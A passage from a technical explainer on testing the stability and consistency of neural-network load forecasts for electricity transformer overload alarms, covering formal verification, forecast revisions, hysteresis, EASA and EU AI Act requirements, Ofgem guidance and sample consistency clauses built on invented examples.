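The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. For the ordinary 793-bus network, that range is 0.75 to 3,820, which is too wide to be of much use. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to loose approximations and a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds. The penalty narrowed the range greatly but hardly changed the test results, so much of the improvement may come from making the networks easier to bound rather than safer.

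The paper describes its method as verifying all operational constraints, but the method calculates a guaranteed bound on how far each constraint could be violated, and few of these bounds are zero. The penalty eliminated any possible line overload on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, it cut the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the reference voltage to 0.35 times. The researchers accept that this may still be too large for widespread use. With the penalty, training the 793-bus network took 28 hours instead of 20, and its predictions matched the actual loads at individual buses less closely.

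The newest work, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), verifies graph neural networks that follow the layout of the grid, with each bus exchanging information with its neighbours along the lines. The paper uses grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses and allows for errors in both bus and line data. Its method records which input error each number depends on, so it avoids the contradiction between A and B in the invented network and would give the exact range of 18.5 to 19.3 MVA there.

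The guarantees apply only to a fixed grid layout, so they don't cover a line being switched out. The paper also uses a single variable to control the error in a given quantity at every bus, so all those errors grow and shrink together. Independent sensor errors would need a variable for each bus, and a guarantee for shared errors doesn't automatically extend to independent ones.

Each of these proofs applies only to the weights that were verified. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks trained from different seeds can differ greatly in how much stability a verifier can prove. An operator therefore has to repeat the verification after every retraining.

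### When a forecast should change

New information, such as a colder weather forecast, can justify a large revision. A predictable revision of any size is a fault, because the earlier forecast could have included it. If the 9 p.m. forecast is on average 0.4 MVA higher than the noon forecast, the operator can improve the noon forecast by adding 0.4 MVA to it.

Reversals are also predictable. Suppose that in the invented operator's records, a forecast that rises between noon and 9 p.m. usually loses 80% of the rise by midnight. On Monday the forecast rose from 19.2 to 20.6 MVA, so the best estimate at 9 p.m. was 20.6 − 0.8 × 1.4, or about 19.5 MVA, which would not have raised the alarm. If one rise instead tends to follow another, the model is responding too slowly and engineers get their warnings late. The operator needs records from many days to establish either pattern.

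A second check uses the size of the revisions. If error means actual load minus forecast, then:

noon error = nine o'clock error + revision

When the nine o'clock forecast makes full use of its information, its error is uncorrelated with the revision from the noon forecast, so the variance of the noon error equals the variance of the nine o'clock error plus that of the revision. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.9 MVA at noon and 0.6 MVA at nine, the revisions should have a standard deviation of √(0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.67 MVA. If the observed standard deviation is 1.0 MVA, the forecast is changing more than the new information justifies.

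Both checks assume that the model is meant to predict the average outcome. A forecast deliberately set high to avoid missing overloads may fall predictably as the day approaches and the uncertainty shrinks.

### Making forecasts steadier

Developers can train a network to revise its forecasts less. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) describes N-BEATS-S, a version of the deep forecasting network N-BEATS trained to reduce both forecast error and the change between successive forecasts. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) compares N-BEATS with a stabilised version on M3 and M4, two standard collections of forecasting data. On M4, stabilising the network cut the average change by 18% and increased the error by 1.6%. On M3, it cut the change by 26% and slightly reduced the error.

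Forecasters can also blend each new forecast with the previous one without changing the network. These are the paper's results for N-BEATS on M4. Both measures are scaled, and lower is better.

| Weight on the previous forecast | Error | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.307 |
| 0.2 | 0.634 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 0.651 | 0.147 |
| 0.8 | 0.683 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0 |

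A weight of 0.4 removed almost a third of the change with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the original revisions were noise. Eliminating revisions altogether increased the error by 18%, because the forecast could no longer respond to new information.

Average error is a poor guide to what blending does to an overload alarm. Suppose cold weather justifiably raises the forecast from 19.2 to 20.6 MVA. With a weight of 0.4 on the earlier forecast, the blend is 20.04 MVA and the alarm still sounds. With a weight of 0.6, the blend is 19.76 MVA and the engineer gets no warning until a later forecast. Yet on M4, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the average error by only about 2%.

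Retraining can also cause revisions if the operator installs new weights between two forecasts. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) tested how often retraining is worthwhile for global models, which learn from many series at once, as the invented network does from several hundred transformers. It found that businesses could retrain these models less often without losing accuracy, which would lower costs and make forecasts steadier.

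The paper lists energy companies among those that could benefit, but two of its three datasets, M5 and VN1, contain sales records. It also tested only full retraining, not small updates to an existing model. A network operator whose customers are installing heat pumps should check the result on its own data before retraining its models less often.

### Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm

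Even steady forecasts will sometimes hover around the rating, which can switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. Hysteresis prevents this by raising the alarm at one threshold and clearing it at a lower one. Here are six hourly forecasts for an invented transformer rated at 20 MVA.

| Forecast (MVA) | 19.9 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 20 | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off |
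| On above 20, off below 19.5 | Off | On | On | On | On | Off |

The system raises two alarms with the single threshold and one with hysteresis. In the automatic version, hysteresis would avoid a pair of switching operations.

The gap between the thresholds for sounding and clearing an alarm must be at least as wide as the fluctuations it is meant to absorb. Under the sensitivity limit from the start of this section, meter error can move the forecast by 0.6 MVA either way, so two forecasts for the same true load can differ by 1.2 MVA. An alarm that sounds above 20 MVA and clears below 18.8 MVA will never switch back and forth because of meter error alone.

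The wider the gap, the later the alarm clears. If the forecast falls by 0.1 MVA an hour, an alarm with a gap of 0.5 MVA clears five hours later than it would with a single threshold, and one with a gap of 1.2 MVA clears twelve hours later. For an advisory alarm, this delay is mostly a nuisance. An automatic system would keep the transferred load on the neighbouring transformer during the delay, so the operator has to check that the neighbouring transformer can carry it.

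An overload alarm should have its upper threshold at the rating and the whole gap below it, so that the gap does not delay the alarm. If the operator instead centres a 0.5 MVA gap on the 20 MVA rating, the alarm sounds only above 20.25 MVA. A forecast rising by 0.1 MVA an hour would then raise the alarm two and a half hours late, and one that peaked at 20.2 MVA would never raise it.

Hysteresis also makes the alarm depend on earlier forecasts. At 19.8 MVA, it may be on or off, depending on whether an earlier forecast exceeded 20 MVA. An investigator who reruns the model with the logged inputs can reproduce the forecast exactly and still get the wrong alarm state, unless the operator also logged whether the alarm was already on.

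## What existing rules and standards ask for

Regulators have published little about most of these tests. The main exception is European aviation, whose safety agency treats stable training and stable predictions as separate objectives. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently but does not define "consistently". Britain's energy regulator is still consulting on voluntary guidance.

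### Five objectives from aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is for companies that want approval to use machine learning in aviation systems that affect safety or the environment. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. The transformer alarm only gives advice, so it would be Level 1 if it were an aviation system.

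EASA sets numbered objectives and suggests ways for an applicant to show that it has met them. Five bear directly on consistency.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Nearest term in the transformer example |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Chooses measures of stability and robustness before training, and an acceptable level for each | Sets the limits for input stability |
| LM-07-SL | Provides evidence that the training process is reproducible | Retraining stability |
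| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the learning algorithm | Retraining stability |
| LM-12 | Verifies that the trained model is stable when its inputs fluctuate normally | Input stability |
| LM-13 | Verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Unusual conditions and attacks |

LM-02 determines how strict the stability tests are, but EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they generally depend on the use case. The network operator could decide that an error of 0.2 °C may move its forecast by at most 0.3 MVA, or by at most 3 MVA, and LM-02 doesn't rule out the looser limit. This flexibility makes sense because no single number would suit both a collision-avoidance system and software that looks for corrosion. EASA restricts the choice a little. The applicant must set its levels in the planning documents, before formal training, which makes it harder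 to choose a limit to fit the results. The disturbances it tests must also represent the operational design domain (ODD), so an operator whose thermometers have errors of 0.2 °C couldn't test with errors of 0.01 °C.

The "SL" in LM-07-SL stands for supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers, as the load network does. EASA links reproducibility to variance, which is how much a model depends on the particular sample of data it learned from, and suggests estimating variance with methods such as bootstrapping. It also accepts a simpler model that fits the data less closely, as long as it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models often have lower variance. An operator can reproduce the network's weights exactly by fixing the random seed and using deterministic software, but EASA seems to want more evidence of reproducible training than that.

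Under a neighbouring objective, LM-08, EASA suggests that the applicant measure variance as the statistical variance of the error on the training data. This doesn't quite match the aim here. If the operator trains ten networks and each makes exactly 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the variance of their error rates is zero, yet two of them could disagree on as many as 100 cases. The operator would have to compare the networks' predictions case by case to find this out.

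LM-11 comes closer to such a comparison. EASA wants applicants to consider what happens when training data points change, the data contain noise or some labels are wrong. It also mentions random starting weights, the optimisation method and the training settings as possible sources of instability. These are the main causes of disagreement between retrained models. But LM-11 only requires an analysis. LM-02 requires acceptable levels for model stability, but EASA's advice on those levels concerns disturbances in operation, so it isn't clear that the applicant must limit disagreement between training runs. An operator could report under LM-11 that 8% of alarms change after retraining, without having set a limit on such changes.

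For LM-12, the applicant tests whether ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise affect the output. The tests must cover the whole ODD, including rare values of one operating condition (edge cases) and rare combinations of several (corner cases).

Another objective, LM-16, would have exposed the problem with networks C and D, which fitted the past data equally well but differed by 3.5 MVA on the first severely cold Sunday. Under LM-16, the applicant checks that its performance tests cover every pair of ODD parameters. Temperature and day of the week are one such pair, so the operator would have noticed that it had no test data for severely cold weekends. It could then have simulated some, since EASA prefers real test data but accepts synthetic data as a supplement, or excluded those days from the ODD. Testing pairs can still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as severe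 cold on a Sunday when a large factory is running.

LM-13 covers bad weather, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial inputs designed to make the model fail. EASA considers formal verification promising here but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations, which check one small region of inputs at a time.

This limitation makes it hard to prove anything about the whole ODD. In Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's work on a small power grid, each check took 5.5 seconds on average. If a model has three inputs and the operator divides each into ten bands, there are 1,000 regions to check, which would take about an hour and a half at that speed. With ten inputs there are ten billion regions, and the checks would take more than 1,700 years. An operator would have to limit its proofs to the most important regions, such as those where the forecast is close to the rating, and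 rely on sampling elsewhere.

### A guarantee about future accuracy

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, concerns overall performance instead of individual predictions. The applicant has to put a number on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error during development and its error in service. EASA gives this example of a bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

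*n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the model can fit. Suppose the operator has three years of daily records for 300 transformers, or about 330,000 examples, and its network has a VC dimension of 10,000. With δ at 5%, the gap is less than 0.36. If the network's error rate is 5% in training, the operator can be sure only that it will be less than 41% in service.

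EASA recognises that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. For now, it allows applicants to calculate a bound from a large separate test set, which does not grow with the network's complexity. With 1,000 independent test cases, a standard formula bounds the gap at about 4 percentage points at the same confidence level. The true uncertainty would be greater for the operator, because 300 transformers share the same weather and its cases would not be fully independent. Even a tight bound would not show which cases the network gets wrong, so it could not show whether its replacement would get the same ones wrong.

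### Hardware, repeat runs and updates

None of EASA's objectives for training or implementation simply requires a model to give the same output twice. The closest ones cover the move from the computer that trained the model to the one that will run it. Under IMP-01, the applicant states how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that converting or optimising the model has preserved the properties it is supposed to keep. Under IMP-07, the applicant assesses differences in hardware and software, including mathematical libraries.

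An applicant can avoid the IMP-07 analysis by doing all the verification on the machine that will run the model. This would suit a network operator that runs its forecasts on one dedicated computer. It would be less practical for a supplier whose customers all use different hardware.

Quantisation can fall under either of two sets of objectives. The applicant can treat it as part of implementation if it has no effect beyond the stated tolerance, but has to assess it along with the training if it changes the model's behaviour. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiments, quantisation changed between 2.7% and 8.0% of image labels, so an applicant could hardly claim that it had no effect. For a load forecast, which set applies would depend on the tolerance.

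EASA also says that existing guidance on aviation hardware does not account for some features of graphics processors, including non-deterministic processing, and that these chips will need separate guidance. Until that guidance exists, applicants that use them have to develop their own argument that the results are repeatable.

CM-01, which covers record-keeping, would help investigators more. It requires the applicant to apply version control, change control and archiving to the material it produces over the system's life, and EASA expects this to include the datasets and the tools that transformed them. An operator that kept such records could retrain last year's design as well as rerun last year's model.

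EASA does not currently accept online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights in service, and applicants have to confirm that their systems can't do this. The weights used in service are therefore the same ones that were tested. The rule doesn't prevent an applicant from retraining a model offline and installing the result as a new version, and the concept paper has a separate section on replacing or modifying models already in use. A network operator following the same approach could update its model every month if it verified each version.

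Monthly retraining would make it harder to keep the test data independent, however. EASA warns that if an applicant changes its data or training after seeing the test results, it may need a new, independent test set. Suppose the operator adjusts each month's model until it does well on the same 1,000 transformer-days. After a year, it will have selected a model that suits those days and may do worse on others. Ordinary days are easy to replace, but an operator that sees only a few overloads a year could need several years to collect enough of them for a new test set.

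### What EASA has done since

EASA may refer to material in the concept paper in individual certification projects, although the paper isn't law and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The paper has no authority over electricity networks, water companies or railways, but their engineers can borrow from it.

In May 2024, EASA published the results of a two-year research project on how applicants could meet the harder objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis did the research. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarise it in the final report, *MLEAP* (2024), which gives the consortium's opinion and does not commit EASA.

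The researchers compared three kinds of evidence. Statistical methods calculate measures from test data, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods include field trials and expert review. The table gives part of their assessment.

| What the applicant wants to show | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives stable results | Works | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
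| The trained model is stable | Works | Works | Possible, with limited confidence |
| The system can or can't reach a particular state | Doesn't work | Works | Doesn't work |

The first row means an operator has to assess retraining stability by training several models and comparing them. The researchers think a training algorithm is probably still too large for formal methods to handle. The last row matters for automatic systems. For example, an operator might want to prove that a series of automatic load transfers could never overload the neighbouring transformer, and sampling can't completely rule out an overload.

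These ratings are the researchers' judgements of suitability before testing, so they are weaker evidence than experimental results. But the project also tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Belkacem and colleagues conclude that applicants can apply EASA's requirements on stability and robustness, preferably by combining methods. They also confirm that engineers can verify most of these properties only locally. Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, so LM-04 remains hard to satisfy for deep networks, where it is most needed.

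The summary gives numerical accuracy targets for two of the tasks. The speech system should get no more than 10% of words wrong, and the damage detector should be 95% accurate. The researchers question what 95% accuracy means without knowing how the other 5% of cases are distributed. An operator comparing models A and B would have the same question, since both are 95% accurate but only one detects overloads.

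EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, in which it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported a three-month consultation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unlike the concept paper, in which EASA explored what it might expect, the specifications could become part of the regulatory framework, but they create no duties until the authorities adopt them.

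### The EU AI Act and the word "consistently"

The AI Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. An operator that trains a model for its own use can also be a provider.

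Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes critical infrastructure but covers only safety components. An EU operator's transformer alarm would therefore have to meet Article 15 only if it were a safety component. The July 2026 amendments postponed this duty for these systems to December 2027.

The Act doesn't specify whether "consistently" applies to overall performance or to individual predictions. If it means overall performance, a provider has to keep the system's accuracy and robustness at the right level while it is in use. A retrained model that was as accurate and robust as its predecessor would comply, even if it made different errors. If the word also covers individual predictions, the provider would need to show that an update or a small input change doesn't alter them without good reason.

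The wording suggests that the requirement concerns overall performance rather than individual predictions. "In those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and accuracy is a property of many predictions taken together. A strict rule against changing individual predictions would also be absurd, because a provider could never correct an error without breaking the rule.

Article 15 can reasonably be read as covering at least input stability. Engineers commonly use "robustness" to include how a model responds to noise in a particular input, and the article also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A provider whose forecast jumps by 0.7 MVA because of normal thermometer error would struggle to argue that the forecast is robust, whatever its average accuracy. The text gives much weaker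 support for requiring retraining stability, because two models can each be accurate and resistant to noise and still disagree with each other.

How much this matters depends on the choice of accuracy measure. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the measures it used in the instructions for use. If the provider declares only that model A is 95% accurate, it can replace A with B and truthfully claim the same figure. If it also declares that A catches all 40 overloads in the test set, B no longer matches the declared performance, because it catches none. A provider that reports overload detection separately would therefore have to notice the most dangerous changes even on the narrower interpretation.

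Some changes would still go undetected. Suppose the old and new models each catch 38 of the 40 overloads, but the old model caught the two that the new one misses. Both have a detection rate of 95%, yet the new model has introduced two harmful flips. Only a comparison of individual predictions would reveal them, and Article 15 doesn't require that comparison on the narrower interpretation.

Unlike EASA's current approach, the Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service. Providers of such systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. In the transformer example, an engineer who responds to an alarm by moving load off the transformer also lowers the load that the meter records. A model that learns from those records without accounting for the transfer could treat the warning as an error and predict a lower load next time.

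Article 15 sets no numerical limits. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for drafting, are supposed to supply technical detail. Providers don't have to use them, but once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Such a standard could largely determine what "consistently" means in practice. If it required only average accuracy after each update, few providers would count harmful flips voluntarily. Bisconti and Galisai propose that developers measure how much results vary under realistic conditions, which would bring the standards closer to testing consistency directly. The standards would still need to specify whether "results" means overall scores or individual predictions.

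### International standards and NIST

Standards bodies do not all use "robust" in the same way, so an operator that asks its supplier for a "robust" model may get evidence about a different property from the one it meant. Belkacem and colleagues compared EASA's terms with those of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. EASA uses "stability" for a model's response to normal inputs and "robustness" for its response to adverse ones, while ISO/IEC standards on AI mostly use "robustness" for both.

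If a supplier reports that a model passed a robustness test, the operator needs to know which inputs the supplier changed, by how much, and how far the output moved. The test might have added ordinary meter noise, simulated a failed meter, or searched for the worst combination of small errors. The operator needs the same details if the supplier cites the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which includes formal methods.

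Some standards apply to the organisation rather than the model. Ofgem mentions two that may support good practice. ISO/IEC 42001 provides an auditable framework for managing AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. A well-run management system might require staff to compare each new model with the old one. But a company could have sound procedures for approving updates and still set a poor limit on how much the two models may disagree, so a certificate for the management system would not replace the comparison. All these standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory.

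In the United States, Sheh and Stanley's April 2026 concept note for NIST is the most direct statement about repeatability, because it mentions deterministic behaviour. It outlines planned guidance and imposes no duties. A requirement for determinism would not cover whether predictions stay consistent when a model is retrained.

### Ofgem's voluntary approach

Ofgem regulates the British companies most like the invented network operator. Its existing advice on AI is *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), now in its second edition. The May 2026 update added material on transparency and explainability, including a new practice for organisations, in response to the growing use of more advanced AI systems. Ofgem encourages companies to adopt the guidance as good practice. It supplements the existing regulatory regime, and companies must still comply with their legal duties, including those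 on health and safety.

In June 2026, Ofgem asked for views on AI assurance, the evidence that an AI system works as it should. The call for input closed on 12 August and proposed no new legal or regulatory requirements. It lists robustness testing, stress testing, independent review and monitoring as possible approaches. It also describes updates as part of a system's periodic review, and includes robustness under changing operational conditions in what assurance can cover.

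Most kinds of consistency test could fit these ideas, but Ofgem has not specified any. It asks what level of rigour is appropriate for high-impact or safety-critical uses, and its early discussions with the sector suggested that companies lack a shared understanding of how much evidence is enough. Two operators could therefore both say they had tested the robustness of their load forecasts, even if one had added noise to a hundred past inputs and the other had proved a limit for every transformer.

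Ofgem wants assurance to focus on outcomes, including whether AI systems give safe and effective results in practice. This leaves companies free to choose their methods, and it can reveal failures in the control room that laboratory tests miss. But rare events produce too few outcomes to show quickly whether an update was safe. Suppose the operator has 12 overloads a year, and a new model misses 10% of them where the old one missed 5%. The expected number of missed overloads rises only from 0.6 to 1.2 a year. If the misses are independent, the new model has a 28% chance of missing none in its first year. The operator could learn more in an afternoon by running both models on past overloads and looking at every case where they disagree.

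Ofgem also wants assurance to take account of the wider energy system, including how problems might spread between connected parts of it. For the transformer system, that would mean testing the forecasts together with the switches in the automatic version, and with the engineer's response in the advisory version. The model's accuracy figures alone would not be enough for either test.

Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* is a consultation on introducing good practice guidance. Such guidance could lead more operators to test consistency, particularly if customers and insurers start to expect it, but the law would still not require these tests.

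The industry body techUK wants regulators to coordinate. It has asked those responsible for critical infrastructure to publish shared expectations for AI assurance and criteria for when decisions that rely on AI need extra safeguards. It also wants suppliers and buyers to reuse assurance evidence to avoid duplicating work. This would save money, but if a supplier sells a later version than the one it tested, whether the evidence still applies depends on retraining stability. The shared expectations could require suppliers to state which version they tested and how often the current version's predictions differ from that version's.

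### How the main documents compare

This table compares EASA's concept paper, Article 15 of the AI Act and Ofgem's call for input. The three documents differ most in how they treat retraining.

| | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Ofgem call for input, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None by itself, but EASA may refer to it in certification projects | Binding, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | None |
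| Repeatability | Indirectly, through tolerances and checks on hardware and software | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Input stability | Yes, in LM-12, with adverse conditions in LM-13 | Through robustness | Robustness and stress testing are possible approaches |
| Retraining stability | Yes, in LM-07-SL and LM-11 | Only if "consistently" covers individual predictions | Not explicitly |
| Updates | No online learning; change control for new versions | Performance must stay consistent throughout the lifecycle | Part of periodic review |
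| Numerical limit on inconsistency | None; the applicant sets acceptable levels for model stability | None | None |

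## Writing a consistency requirement

None of these documents sets a numerical limit, so an operator that wants one has to write it into its own contracts and procedures. A testable clause specifies the comparison, the cases it covers, the metric, the limit and the confidence level. "The model shall be consistent" can't be tested because it specifies none of these. The confidence level is how sure the operator must be that the model's true rate is within the limit. It is needed because a model can pass a short test by luck.

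### Working back from the hazard

A limit should follow from the harm the operator wants to prevent. In the invented example, an overload that nobody acts on can overheat and damage a transformer. Suppose the operator's 300 transformers have 12 overloads a year in total, and each transformer has a thermal relay that disconnects it if it gets too hot.

| Step | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable damage from overloads that nobody acts on | Operator's decision | 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years |
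| Chance that the relay fails to disconnect | Relay test records | 5% |
| Tolerable overloads that nobody acts on | 0.05 ÷ 5% | 1 a year |
| Reserve for alarms that sound but get no response | Control-room records | 0.2 a year |
| Left for overloads that the model misses | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 a year |
| Overloads that the approved model misses | 5% of 12 | 0.6 a year |
| Left for new misses after an update | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 a year, or 1.7% of overloads |

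The last row limits harmful flips. It is slightly stricter than necessary because it does not account for overloads that the new model detects and the approved one did not.

The relay makes a twentyfold difference, so the operator should check that it is independent of the model. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor that the relay also uses causes one in ten missed overloads, and the relay always fails in those cases. The relay's overall failure rate then rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the tolerable number of overloads that nobody acts on falls from 1 a year to 0.34, which is fewer than the approved model already misses.

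The relay prevents damage by cutting off the transformer, which can leave customers without power. An operator setting a limit on power cuts therefore can't count the relay as a safeguard. If the operator tolerates one such power cut every two years, and every overload that nobody acts on causes one, the approved model's 0.6 misses a year exceed the limit of 0.5. A consistency clause can't fix this, so the operator needs a more accurate model or another safeguard.

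### Five sample clauses

These clauses are illustrations for the transformer alarm, and all their numbers are invented.

> *Illustration 1 (repeatability).* When the operator reruns the installed model on inputs logged in the past year, the forecast shall be identical on the original computer and within 0.001 MVA on the backup computer. On the backup, the alarm decision shall match on at least 99.99% of transformer-days, with 95% confidence.

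This allows about 11 mismatched alarms a year across 300 transformers, all on days when the forecast was within 0.001 MVA of the rating.

> *Illustration 2: input stability.* On every transformer-day in the operational design domain with a forecast above 18 MVA, any combination of errors of up to 0.5 MW in the load reading and 0.2 °C in the temperature reading shall change the forecast by at most 0.5 MVA. The supplier shall prove this limit, or show by testing, with 95% confidence, that it holds on at least 99% of those days.

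If the supplier proves the limit and the operator lowers the alarm threshold to 19.5 MVA, normal instrument error can't prevent an alarm that perfect readings would have triggered at 20 MVA. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

> *Illustration 3: retraining stability.* The supplier shall train ten models by the approved procedure, each with its own random seed and bootstrap sample of the training data. On the overloads in the test set, the alarm decisions of any two of these models shall differ in at most 3.3% of cases on average, with 95% confidence.

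The limit is twice the 1.7% from the hazard calculation because, when one model replaces another that is equally good, about half of their disagreements about overloads will be harmful flips. A procedure that fails this test will probably produce updates that fail the next test.

> *Illustration 4: harmful flips.* Before installing a new model, the operator shall compare it with the model named in the current approval, using all recorded and simulated overloads in the operational design domain. Overloads that the approved model caught and the new model misses shall make up at most 1.7% of the total, with 95% confidence.

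The clause includes simulated overloads because 12 real ones a year are far too few to demonstrate such a low rate. It requires each update to be compared with the approved model rather than last month's because small losses add up. Twelve monthly updates could each lose 1.7% of overloads and still pass, but together lose 20%.

> *Illustration 5: abstention and fallback.* When forecasts from five separately trained networks differ by more than 1.5 MVA, the system shall withhold its forecast, tell the engineer, and use the transformer's highest load from the past three winters instead. Over a year, it shall withhold forecasts for at most 3% of all transformer-days and at most 10% of overloads, with 95% confidence. Any overload that the fallback misses shall count as a missed overload.

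For 300 transformers, a rate of 3% means nine cases a night. The fallback has to work in the conditions that trigger it. Network C's and Network D's predictions for the first severely cold Sunday differed by 3.5 MVA. If C's prediction was right, a fallback that copied the previous mild week's load would have missed the overload, but one that used the highest load from past winters would have raised the alarm.

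### Why one disagreement rate is a poor limit

A single rule, such as "the new model shall disagree with the old one on at most 1% of cases", would be simpler than the third and fourth clauses, but it would count a missed overload the same as a false alarm. Suppose the approved model catches all 40 overloads in the invented test set of 1,000 transformer-days. Candidate E also catches them all but raises 40 extra false alarms, so it disagrees with the approved model on 4% of cases. Candidate F misses 5 overloads and otherwise gives the same answers as the approved model, so it disagrees on 0.5%. The rule would reject E, which wastes some of the engineer's time, and accept F, which misses one overload in eight.

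Counting only new errors doesn't fix this. The negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as new errors divided by all cases, is also 0.5% for F. The limit therefore has to be set as a share of the overloads, as in the fourth clause.

Net accuracy hides losses that are offset by gains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways to train an image question-answering model to decline questions that have no valid answer. One method reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones.

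A count of harmful flips can miss ways in which a new model is worse than the old one. The new model may still catch an overload with the recorded inputs but miss it when those inputs change slightly, even though the old model would still have caught it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these cases robustness negative flips. They are another reason to repeat the input stability test after every update.

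The operator can calculate an overall disagreement rate tonight, without waiting for tomorrow's loads. This makes the rate useful for deciding when to look more closely, although it is a poor condition for approval.

### Scores for single predictions

The abstention clause relies on disagreement among several networks. Nuclear researchers have proposed scoring each prediction by its distance from the training data instead.

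*Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Dinh and Bao, 2023) calculates the score as e^(−2*D*), where *D* is the scaled distance from the new case to the nearest training example. The score is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the score is below a cut-off, the control system rejects the prediction and uses a backup function.

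They tested the score on a simulated reactor in which one coolant pump slows down. A network predicted the peak fuel temperature, and they counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C. They used a deliberately poor network so there would be many errors to detect.

| | Faults like those in training | More severe faults, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
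| Correct predictions rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |

The score caught about 90% of the wrong predictions for the unfamiliar faults, but it also rejected 35.5% of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues call the share of accepted predictions that are wrong "peril" and the share of correct predictions that the system rejects "degradation". Tuning the score on the training scenarios to minimise peril gave zero peril and 10.5% degradation, while tuning it to minimise degradation gave zero degradation and 11.6% peril. Because reducing one can increase the other, an abstention clause needs a limit on each.

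This experiment used only three variables, but a load forecast may have dozens. Distances are harder to interpret when inputs vary on different scales. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024) proposes adjusting the calculation for how much each input varies.

A larger test shows how much depends on the definition of failure. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a slow simulator of severe reactor accidents. They averaged a similar distance over each 72-hour forecast, accepted the forecasts closest to the training data, and sent the rest to the simulator. They counted a forecast as a statistical failure if it was less accurate than predicting each variable's average.

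With one trained network, the screen accepted 202 of 550 scenarios, and none of the 202 was a statistical failure. This gives 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below 1.47%, which is roughly the evidence needed to show that harmful flips are within the 1.7% limit. The other 348 scenarios went to the simulator and included all 18 failures, so the simulator ran about 19 scenarios for each failure avoided.

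However, an average of 8.8% of accepted forecasts broke an engineering criterion, for example by getting the peak core temperature wrong by more than 100 K. The distance score was barely better than chance at ranking these cases. The number of violations also varied with the training seed. Four networks trained by the same procedure had 26, 11, 8 and 26 violations among roughly 200 accepted forecasts each, so an operator that tested only the third network would have badly underestimated how often the procedure produces them. Jeong and colleagues say that their score is not a safety gate. For the transformer alarm, the equivalent mistake would be to accept forecasts because they fit the whole day well, when all that matters is whether the peak exceeds the rating.

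### Retraining without deploying

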